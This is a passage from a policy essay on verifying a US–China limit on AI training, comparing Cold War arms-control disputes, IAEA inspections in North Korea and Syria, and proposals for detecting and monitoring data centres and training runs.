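Getting an answer was slower. The United States saw the unfamiliar silos in 1973, raised the issue in 1975 and closed the case in 1977. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, and the United States didn't raise that complaint until 1975 either. McCrory explained that analysts had needed time to measure the missile, and Graybeal added that American officials had argued about how to approach the problem. An inspectorate would not have removed these delays, because most of them came before the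 United States had told anyone outside its own government. The record supports only the claim that two rivals can start talking quickly once one of them has decided to raise a complaint.

The case for protecting sources is stronger. In the SA-5 dispute, the United States could describe what the radar was doing without explaining how it knew, because the Soviet Union already knew what its own radar had done and there was no third party to persuade. An international body would have needed much more evidence.

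Graybeal said that the United States could always show its photographs if its security was at stake, as it had during the Cuban missile crisis, but that it had not needed to. He also worried that the Soviet Union would use the commission to learn how much American intelligence could detect. An AI agreement would raise the same worry, and it might be greater if the evidence came from inside a company's network.

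The lack of an outside judge can also make it easier for a government to back down. The United States shrank and then removed its shelters without admitting concealment, and the Soviet Union stopped using its radar without admitting a test. A formal ruling would have had a losing side, and a government that expects to lose has a reason to delay the hearing or reject the judge.

Sometimes the two sides settled a case by clarifying the rule. In 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar for missile defence on the Kamchatka Peninsula. Kamchatka was not on the list of test ranges that the United States had drawn up in 1972, but an older radar of the same general kind was already there when the treaty was signed, which made the case ambiguous. The two sides agreed to treat Kamchatka as an existing test range and clarified how either side could establish new ones.

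All of this depends on both governments wanting a settlement. If one insists that it has complied and the other doesn't believe it, the commission can't resolve the dispute, which can go on for years, as it did in the 1980s over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. A government can also stop using the commission seriously without leaving it. According to Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, the role of the Standing Consultative Commission was heavily downplayed during President Ronald Reagan's first term, and public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful talks there even harder.

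Either side can also leave. Under Article XV of the ABM Treaty, a party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to describe those events, but nobody could overrule its decision. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty's clauses protecting satellites and its duty to discuss compliance ended with it.

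Russia was able to stop verification under New START without withdrawing from the treaty. It suspended its participation in 2023, and no court or inspectorate could order it to resume. The treaty expired in February 2026. The three-way talks that Trump advocated in September would not by themselves give anyone the right to inspect a missile base.

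## How far limits on AI can be checked from outside

Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they could not verify a limit on AI training by themselves, because a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. They would find the largest sites but would probably miss small ones.

### Which sites a rival could find

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity (the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in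 2025) would have to be in a declared site.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably trace sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines, and its waste heat shows up in thermal images. The owner could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from above. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so a government might convert one into a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit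 every smelter. Power use would not reveal a small site, since a hundred chips draw only 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they overstate how well a foreign rival could find hidden sites. For the smaller sites, Scher and colleagues assume that the host country's authorities help with the search, which a cheating government would not sincerely allow. They rate satellites as very useful for finding sites of 10,000 or more and somewhat useful for sites of 1,000, but do not rely on them for sites of 100.

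A rival could also start from the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that the more of a country's chips investigators can account for, the fewer are left for secret work. But even a small unaccounted-for share can be a lot of chips. If a hypothetical country had 2 million chips and investigators could account for 95% of them, the remaining 100,000 would fill ten sites of 10,000. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100s into China, and uncertainty that large would make any such count unreliable.

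Splitting a training run across several sites would make it even harder to detect. Harack and colleagues assume, to be deliberately pessimistic, that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each could then do about as much work as one site of 10,000, and a rival might not find any of them.

### How quickly a run could cross the limit

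To work out training times, Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but twice as fast to process. They also assume 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed. An H100 then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. To reach 10^22 operations, the level above which a run would need approval under the draft, sixteen H100s need

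10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about 7.3 days. Reaching the ban at 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years, which is one reason the draft leaves such small groups unmonitored. Ten thousand chips get there in about 28 hours.

The table extends the same arithmetic to other sizes and adds the limit of 10^26 operations that served as an example at the start.

| H100-equivalents | Can outsiders find the site? | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
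|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | Very difficult | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |

A check that begins when training begins may therefore come too late. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country has 24 hours to open a suspected site after the treaty's council calls for an inspection. A 28-hour training run would be nearly over by then, even if analysts had noticed it at once and nobody had disputed what they saw. Inspectors might still prove the violation afterwards, but the government would already have the model and could have copied it elsewhere.

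Looking for an undeclared data centre before it starts work is more realistic than trying to catch a run in progress. A large data centre takes far longer than a day to build, and an undeclared one would violate the draft even with its chips switched off. This approach helps only with secret sites big enough to see. The operator of a declared site has the chips legally and could switch from permitted work to a forbidden run at any time.

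A higher limit on training would be much easier to check from outside. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a secret site of 10,000 chips would need almost four months to reach it, and a site of 1,000 would take so long that it would hardly be worth hiding. Scher and colleagues want a lower limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

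### Why smaller sites come to matter

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 next year, 1,100 the year after and 370 the year after that, for a run of the same length. In a little over two years, the site needed to train it would shrink from a size that intelligence services can probably trace to one they may well miss.

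The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. Chips also improve, and a site with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to conceal.

Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. MIRI's draft instead restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This might slow the problem, but the restriction is even harder to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, which would leave nothing to see in satellite images.

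### What has to go inside the building

Even a complete map of the world's AI chips would not show what they were computing. Harack and colleagues find that a site's overall power use reveals very little about the work being done there. Detailed readings from the equipment inside are not yet enough to identify that work reliably, even when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. Spies and hackers can learn a great deal about particular projects, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could give a government steady access to everything its rival's data centres do.

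The host therefore has to let the other side place equipment or people inside its facilities. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who stay on site, and switching off chips wherever monitoring is inadequate. Inspectors could also require operators to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one (inference), so slow cables would make training impractical but still allow inference. This would probably stop working if developers learned to train efficiently across distant sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

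Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without showing them to a rival. Suppose an American company claims it trained a model within the limit. Equipment in its data centre would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and programs the chips used. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if the company later substituted different data. The company would then send the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

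In the earlier example of the company that trained one model in two periods, the codes could show that the second period began with exactly the model the first produced, but not how to interpret the rule.

Several leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes, but China would have to trust that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its chips, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei. This would be hard to check because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect them all without destroying the chip.

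The alternative is for the two countries to build or examine simpler devices together and put them in the network between the chips. Engineers might produce such devices after several months of focused work, but Harack and colleagues leave open how much it would cost to install them everywhere and how long it would take. The neutral data centre is also still a proposal. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort.

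Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, are also hopeful about the long run. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

- security features in the chips
- taps that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
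- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Satellite photographs are not a layer. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

A determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers solve a long list of problems. Engineers still have to design suitable taps and sensors, or find existing ones that would work. They also need tamper-proof cases for servers and small computing clusters that both sides can trust, and software that can tell from the copied data whether a cluster did only the work its operator declared.

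Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner, but it is unclear how well these would work. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues add that third parties would find intelligence harder to verify, so it would do less to convince the Indonesian or Brazilian government, for example.

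Their proposals also suit a high limit better than a low one, because they deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand chips would cross MIRI's limit in 12 days.

Engineers had begun to build some verification tools by 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is a hardware firm that makes such tools, so it stands to gain from that support. It is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips for a pilot system that repeats some of the declared work and compares the results. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its successes and its failures. These pilots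 could show whether the methods work on a few racks, but it would be much harder to make them work throughout a rival's data centres if its government wanted to cheat.

### The case against signing

A week before Trump and Xi met, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*. The paper supports talks and crisis channels but opposes binding limits, arguing that they would be hard to verify and easy to break.

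R Street draws on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and the signatories planned their fleets around it. When Japan pulled out in 1934, the others were left with navies designed for limits that Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure. It sees no equivalent of tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do. It also argues that outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that was breaking the rules.

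The naval treaty is a poor example of weak verification, because Japan left openly and Harack and colleagues count the naval treaties of that period among those that countries could monitor well enough by their own means. The biological weapons treaty had no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Its failure is a good reason not to sign an unverified ban, but it is weak evidence against a verified one. Governments spent decades working on how to verify a chemical weapons ban before they agreed to one.

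R Street is right about parameters, but negotiators could instead count chips and the operations used in training, as MIRI's draft does. Better algorithms make these measures less reliable every year, so they would need regular revision, unlike tonnage.

Verification researchers mostly agree with R Street about what is possible today but disagree about what to do next. Amodo wants governments to develop the tools before they need them, as they did for nuclear weapons. One precedent it draws on is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. R Street warns American negotiators against even "verifiable metrics", partly because it fears Treasury officials would choose bad ones. But avoiding all such metrics would leave AI as hard to verify as R Street says it is now.

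Harack and colleagues also argue that quick and accurate detection, with a credible threat of punishment, would make cheating riskier. They are responding to the claim that a country risks little by cheating, which they say is true when the other side can't detect it or won't respond.

Verification offers less protection against a government that leaves the agreement openly, as Japan did. Such a government could start training in its declared data centres the same day, and with 10,000 chips it would pass MIRI's limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but it would also end many useful services, so they would rather keep the chips and rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

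The comparison with Japan may exaggerate what a country would gain by leaving first. In 1934 the other navies needed years to build new ships. If China left the agreement, the United States would still have its data centres and could resume training almost as quickly, unless China had secretly developed better methods during the agreement.

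## How an international inspectorate judges a tip

A government that suspects its rival of a secret training run could take its evidence to an inspectorate instead of confronting the rival directly. The inspectorate would test the tip against other evidence, put it to the accused state and issue a finding. No organisation does this for AI, but the IAEA has done it for nuclear programmes, and the documents from its North Korean and Syrian cases are public.

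### From tip to finding

An adjudication usually goes through six steps:

1. A state gives the inspectorate information, such as a satellite photograph or a shipping record.
2. Staff check whether it is genuine, for example by buying their own picture of the same building.
3. They compare it with what the accused state has declared and with anything their own inspectors have measured.
4. They ask the accused state for an explanation.
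5. If the explanation does not settle the matter, they ask to visit the site and take samples.
6. The head of the inspectorate reports to a governing board of member states, which decides whether the accused has broken the agreement, by a vote if necessary.

An accused state has some protection. North Korea's agreement with the IAEA, printed with the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), let North Korea raise any question about how to interpret it with the agency's Board of Governors and take part in the discussion. The Board also had to give North Korea "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance before reporting that the agency could not verify its compliance. North Korea could take many disputes to arbitration but could not appeal against that finding.

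Since the early years of its inspections, the IAEA has accepted that absolute proof of compliance or of a violation is impossible, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a laboratory at Yongbyon for reprocessing, or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

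Inspectors sampled the plutonium that North Korea had declared and the waste left over from reprocessing, and by July 1992 they had found that the two did not match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, explained the problem to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. The waste came from separating plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and inspectors had not seen the waste from the plutonium it had declared. The analyses suggested several rounds of reprocessing but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

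The missing waste was easier to look for than the plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Blix said only that "a third party" had pointed the agency to possible storage sites. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), a history that the agency itself published, names the United States as the source of the satellite images.

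On 14 September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the laboratory. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing its road and planting trees. The second site's layout resembled that of a nuclear waste store the agency knew near Baghdad.

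Blix first asked for an informal visit, because he thought North Korea would find that easier to accept. When this failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, and the inspection can include places the state never declared. The agency had never before used this power to visit an undeclared site.

North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency had a good answer to the second objection. Its own samples of North Korea's plutonium had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it had reason to look for the missing waste and could not ignore American pictures of where it might be.

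The Board met in closed session in late February and saw the pictures. On 25 February it declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", without a vote, and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was violating its inspection agreement, and that the agency could not rule out that nuclear material had gone into weapons. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council, which only invited North Korea to comply.

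The Board found North Korea in violation for refusing to let inspectors into the two sites. It did not find that the country had built a weapon, or even that the sites held waste. An AI inspectorate could use the same approach if a tip came from a source too sensitive to reveal. It could ask to enter a data centre and, if the host refused, report the refusal without having to prove what the chips had been doing. But other governments would still not know whether the original accusation was true. According to Fischer, the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's declaration at the end of 1995.

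### Syria, 2007–11, and what inspectors found later

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir al-Zour in eastern Syria. By the end of October Syria had cleared and levelled the site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) records that the agency did not receive information that the building had been a nuclear reactor until April 2008. The information included allegations that North Korea had helped to build the reactor and that three other places in Syria were connected with it.

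Inspectors visited in June 2008 and took samples, which contained particles of processed uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the building had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose, and after the visit it gave the agency no substantive help with the question. The IAEA's report of the same title (2011) describes how the staff reached a conclusion anyway.

The agency worked out the building's dimensions from commercial satellite pictures taken between 2001 and 2007, and found them comparable to those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Two member states supplied images from shortly after the bombing, which seemed to show a radiation shield and a pool for used fuel among the ruins. The agency bought a radar image to check those images. The radar image was consistent with them, but its limited resolution made it weaker confirmation than a second sharp photograph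 would have been.

The staff also tested Syria's explanations:

| Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials and openings made this unlikely |
| The river pumps supplied a civilian water plant | No pipe joined them to the plant until after the bombing |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and its supply was possibly sufficient |
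| The uranium came from the Israeli missiles | The particles' form and distribution made this improbable |
| The barite, a mineral that can strengthen radiation shielding, was for hospital treatment rooms | The shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing |

Each explanation gave the agency a claim it could check without Syria's help, except for the origin of the uranium, which the agency could not establish. The Soviet Union's own submarine figures had helped American analysts in a similar way.

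On 24 May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor that Syria should have declared. It gave no assessment of the three other places because it had too little information. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* quoted Yukiya Amano, then Director General, as saying that Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate. In a resolution on 9 June, the Board took up the agency's conclusion, found Syria in violation and referred the case to the Security Council (IAEA 2011).

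The conclusion went untested for years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the IAEA had found processed uranium in samples that inspectors took in 2024 at places connected with the reactor site. President Bashar Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in.

The strongest evidence came in the summer of 2026. On 17 July Syria told the agency about another undeclared site, where inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. They also watched workers dig up the remains of the reactor's cooling system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) described the agency's confidential report of 1 September, which confirmed the reactor and linked the three other places to it, one of which had been used to convert uranium or make fuel.

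Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said in August that the work "validates the long-standing evaluation" (Arms Control Association, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In September he said the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The Board closed the case unanimously on 9 September, according to diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*, 2026).

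So the agency had judged the building correctly on incomplete evidence. One success does not establish how often such judgements are right, but it is a good reason not to dismiss "very likely" as a guess. The inspectors did much worse at finding the fuel. They did not locate 73 tonnes of uranium until a new government told them where it was, 18 years after the tip. In *Syria* (2026), Sonia Farrey, speaking for the United Kingdom at the September meeting, supported closing the case but still wanted to know where the material had come from.

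### How many votes it takes to open a door

In the North Korean case, the head of the inspectorate requested the inspection. Some treaties also let a member state request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared the site. The other members can stop the visit, but some treaties make this harder than others.

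Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The nuclear test ban treaty, still not in force, instead requires the accuser to win approval from at least 30 of its council's 51 members, who have 96 hours to decide.

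The difference matters most when many members abstain. Suppose 25 members of a 51-member council support a request, 10 oppose it and 16 abstain. The request fails by five votes under the test ban rule but succeeds under the chemical weapons rule, where blocking it would take 39 votes.

Many governments would want to abstain in a dispute between the United States and China, since they trade with both. If an AI treaty copied the test ban rule, even a well-founded request might therefore not get enough votes. The chemical weapons rule avoids this, but it could let either rival demand entry to the other's laboratories on weak evidence. The convention's main protection against this is managed access, which lets the host cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation. If a state abuses its right to request inspections, the council can also consider making it pay some of the costs.

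Speed would be a problem under either rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host keep inspectors outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Chemicals may leave traces in pipes and soil for much longer, but a data centre's operator could erase its records well within 108 hours. MIRI's draft treaty allows less than a quarter of that time.

### Why nobody has used the chemical weapons right

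No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Winning votes can't be the obstacle, because the accuser doesn't need any, and even a great power would need 30 other council members to stop an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that accusers fear a suspect's great-power patron. If so, the patron must be deterring them outside the council, for example by threatening their trade or aid.

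Accusers have other reasons to hold back. They must name a site, which may reveal what their intelligence services can see. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government has moved the evidence, that government can claim that an international body has cleared it. It can also ask for an inspection in return. Governments do not publish the accusations they decide against making, so it is hard to say which of these reasons matters most.

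Members also have gentler options than a challenge inspection, such as asking for clarification privately or through the council. When Syria was accused of using chlorine as a weapon in 2014, the organisation that administers the convention sent a fact-finding mission with Syria's agreement, and no state had to request a challenge inspection. The unused right to request one may still deter some violations, though nobody can measure this.

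Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that, under an AI treaty, unusual readings from a monitoring network would start an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This could work well at declared data centres, where operators have connected the monitoring equipment. It would help much less with secret sites, where a tip from another government might be the only lead. The treaty's members would also have to agree beforehand on which readings count as unusual, and a rival could argue about that for years.

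### What adjudication gains

An inspectorate can also clear innocent activities. In September 1992, IAEA officials visited another suspected site in North Korea, decided it had nothing to do with nuclear work and stopped pursuing it. In Syria, inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor. Syria's first explanations did not account for them, but in 2011 it let inspectors into a plant at Homs, where the samples fitted a later explanation. The agency then returned the matter to routine inspection, in the same report in which it accused Syria of hiding a much larger reactor.

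A rival government could also have accepted Syria's explanation, as the United States accepted the Soviet Union's explanation of its unfamiliar silos. But an accuser has political reasons to keep pressing a complaint or to drop it. An inspectorate's staff have fewer such reasons, and they can compare the accused state's answer with information the accuser never had.

The second advantage is that other countries have more reason to accept the finding. In 1993 the members of the IAEA's Board saw the evidence on North Korea and demanded access without anyone calling for a vote. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution closing the Syrian case. If the United States alone had announced in 2011 that Syria had built a reactor, governments that remembered its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 would have had good reason to doubt it.

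This advantage depends on the inspectorate having its own evidence. Inspectors at Yongbyon had samples, and those at Deir al-Zour had uranium particles and pipes. An AI inspectorate would need something comparable, such as the codes that Harack and colleagues want data centres to produce from their training runs. Without such evidence, inspectors could do little more than repeat the accuser's claims in more neutral language.

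### Delay, exposed sources and dependence

An inspectorate judges a tip slowly when the accused state resists. In the North Korean case, the finding came about nine months after the first inconsistencies and 51 days after the formal request for an inspection. In the Syrian case, it came more than three years after the tip. In 51 days, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass MIRI's training limit more than 40 times. Two rivals can also argue for years without an inspectorate, so the comparison is a little unfair to inspectorates.

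Protecting sources is a harder problem. The satellite pictures of Yongbyon went first to the IAEA's staff and then to the members of its Board, any of whom could have described them to North Korea. Fischer considers this a useful precedent for giving the agency access to national intelligence. The United States could accept the risk of a leak partly because a government can't easily stop a satellite from passing overhead. But if the evidence came from a hacked company network, the company could shut the hackers out as soon as it learned of the breach. A government might then give the inspectorate only an address, and inspectors would have to find their own reasons for a visit.

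The inspectorate also depends on when the supplier chooses to share a tip. The states that knew about the Syrian reactor in 2007 told the IAEA only after the site had been bombed and bulldozed, which destroyed most of the evidence. The agency formally expressed regret that the information came late and that force was used before it could establish the facts. It had no way to make any state share information sooner, and it could not tell what else its members were withholding. The next comparison, on unequal intelligence, covers which governments gain most from this.

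North Korea used this dependence to defend itself, accusing IAEA officials of joining "a plot" by a hostile country. Blix called the charge unfair, and he could point to the samples. Inspectors in Iraq later in the decade found the same charge much harder to answer.

### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The United Nations had few experts on these weapons, so governments lent most of the staff. The United States also supplied reconnaissance flights and much of the equipment.

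The commission was effective. In 1995, after years of denial, Iraq admitted under pressure from the commission's evidence that it had run a biological weapons programme. But Iraq complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States, and this turned out to be partly true. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote camera system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission's leaders. American officials acknowledged to reporters that intelligence officers had worked on the inspection teams.

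The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and the commission never returned. The revelations made the commission much harder to defend, even to governments that had no sympathy for Iraq. Its successor, which Blix led from 2000, employed inspectors as UN staff. Blix also insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should not expect any in return.

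China would probably bring up Iraq early in any negotiation over AI inspectors, and the United States would have similar fears about inspectors from China. An inspector secretly working for a government might steal a trained model from a data centre, and that model could be worth more to a rival than most intercepted military conversations. North Korea's agreement with the IAEA offers a partial remedy. It let North Korea reject individual inspectors, but the IAEA's Board could step in if repeated refusals held up the work.

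Hiring would be difficult even so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate that could not match those salaries might borrow experts from governments and companies, as UNSCOM did, and many of those experts would be American or Chinese.

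## Which arrangement copes better with unequal intelligence

An inspectorate could give the less informed country evidence that it could not gather itself, if inspectors routinely visit both countries. If they only follow up tips, they will probably spend most of their time investigating the less informed country, because its rival has more tips to offer.

### Collection, openness and skill

One government may know more than its rival because it has better satellites, interception, hackers and agents, or because its specialists are better at working out what the evidence means. The rival's society may also be more open, so that foreign analysts can learn a great deal from newspapers, court records and company announcements without spying.

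Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union. The United States therefore favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

Interpreting intelligence takes skill, which is easy to overlook because a photograph seems to need no explanation. *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (United Nations, 1979) contains the views that governments sent the United Nations in 1979 on a proposed satellite agency. The United States replied that interpreting satellite data takes extensive experience and may depend on information from many other sources. Evidence about AI could be even harder to interpret. A government might steal a complete set of records from a rival's data centre and still need specialists to tell whether they showed a forbidden training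 run.

These advantages may be split between the two countries. The United States might have better satellites than China and still be easier to watch, because American companies announce many of their data centres and local newspapers report on the power lines. China's spies might obtain less, but China might have enough AI engineers to interpret all of it. Neither government publishes what it can find out about the other, so outsiders can only guess at the size of the overall gap.

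### The argument for an inspectorate

The argument that an inspectorate would make up for unequal intelligence has three premises:

1. The less informed side cannot check its rival's compliance alone.
2. An inspectorate would give it the evidence it lacks.
3. With that evidence, it could safely accept limits.

Whether a government can check compliance alone depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that American and Soviet talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. They attribute the difference to satellites, which by then were good enough for each side to monitor the other without its help.

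Both sides would probably need help verifying an AI agreement, since even the best satellites can't show what chips are computing. This makes an inspectorate a little more likely, because even the better-informed government would have reason to want inspectors in the other country.

The second premise is less secure, because it depends on where the inspectorate gets its evidence.

### An example with invented numbers

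Suppose government A catches 80% of B's violations by its own means, while B catches only 30% of A's. They set up an inspectorate that visits both countries routinely, whether or not anyone suspects anything, and catches half of all violations. A violation now escapes only if both the rival and the inspectors miss it. The chance of catching a violation by B is

1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90,

and the chance of catching one by A is

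1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65.

Now suppose that the inspectorate makes no routine visits and investigates only when one government sends a tip about the other. It confirms 90% of the true tips. It therefore confirms 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of B's violations and 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of A's.

| Arrangement | B's violations | A's violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own intelligence | 80% caught | 30% caught | 50 points |
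| Own intelligence and routine inspection | 90% caught | 65% caught | 25 points |
| Inspectorate that only judges tips | 72% confirmed | 27% confirmed | 45 points |

Routine inspection halves the gap because it helps most where a government's own intelligence is worst. If A and B catch shares *a* and *b* by their own means and inspectors catch a share *r*, the gap becomes

(1 − *r*) × (*a* − *b*).

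The gap shrinks slightly when the inspectorate judges tips, but only because it fails to confirm some tips from each side. B's violations are about 2.7 times as likely as A's to come to light, the same ratio as before.

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally good in both countries, tell both governments what they find and never accuse anyone wrongly. It also assumes that they are no more likely to catch violations that a rival has already noticed than ones it has missed. If inspectors and intelligence services tended to notice the same obvious violations, routine inspection would add less. In the extreme case, the inspectors would catch everything B catches, and A would catch everything the inspectors catch. The figures would then be 80% for A and 50% for B, which is still a large gain for B.

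Undeclared data centres are a bigger problem for the calculation. If every violation took place at such sites, routine visits would catch none, and the figures would fall back to 80% and 30%.

B could also get help from third countries. If their tips covered 20% of A's violations, independently of the 30% covered by B's own, the combined tips would cover 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. But if A were the United States, many of the countries with capable intelligence services would be its allies and would hesitate to report it.

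An inspectorate that only judges tips would still protect B from mistaken accusations. A government with better intelligence will probably make more accusations, and some will be wrong. Inspectors could clear B of these, as they cleared one of the suspected sites in North Korea, but this wouldn't help B find out what A is doing.

### Why governments keep tips to themselves

The example also assumes that governments hand over every tip they have, but they often don't. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that states often want to reveal what they know about other states' violations but fear exposing how they found out. An inspectorate can ease this dilemma if it can study and act on secret information without leaking it.

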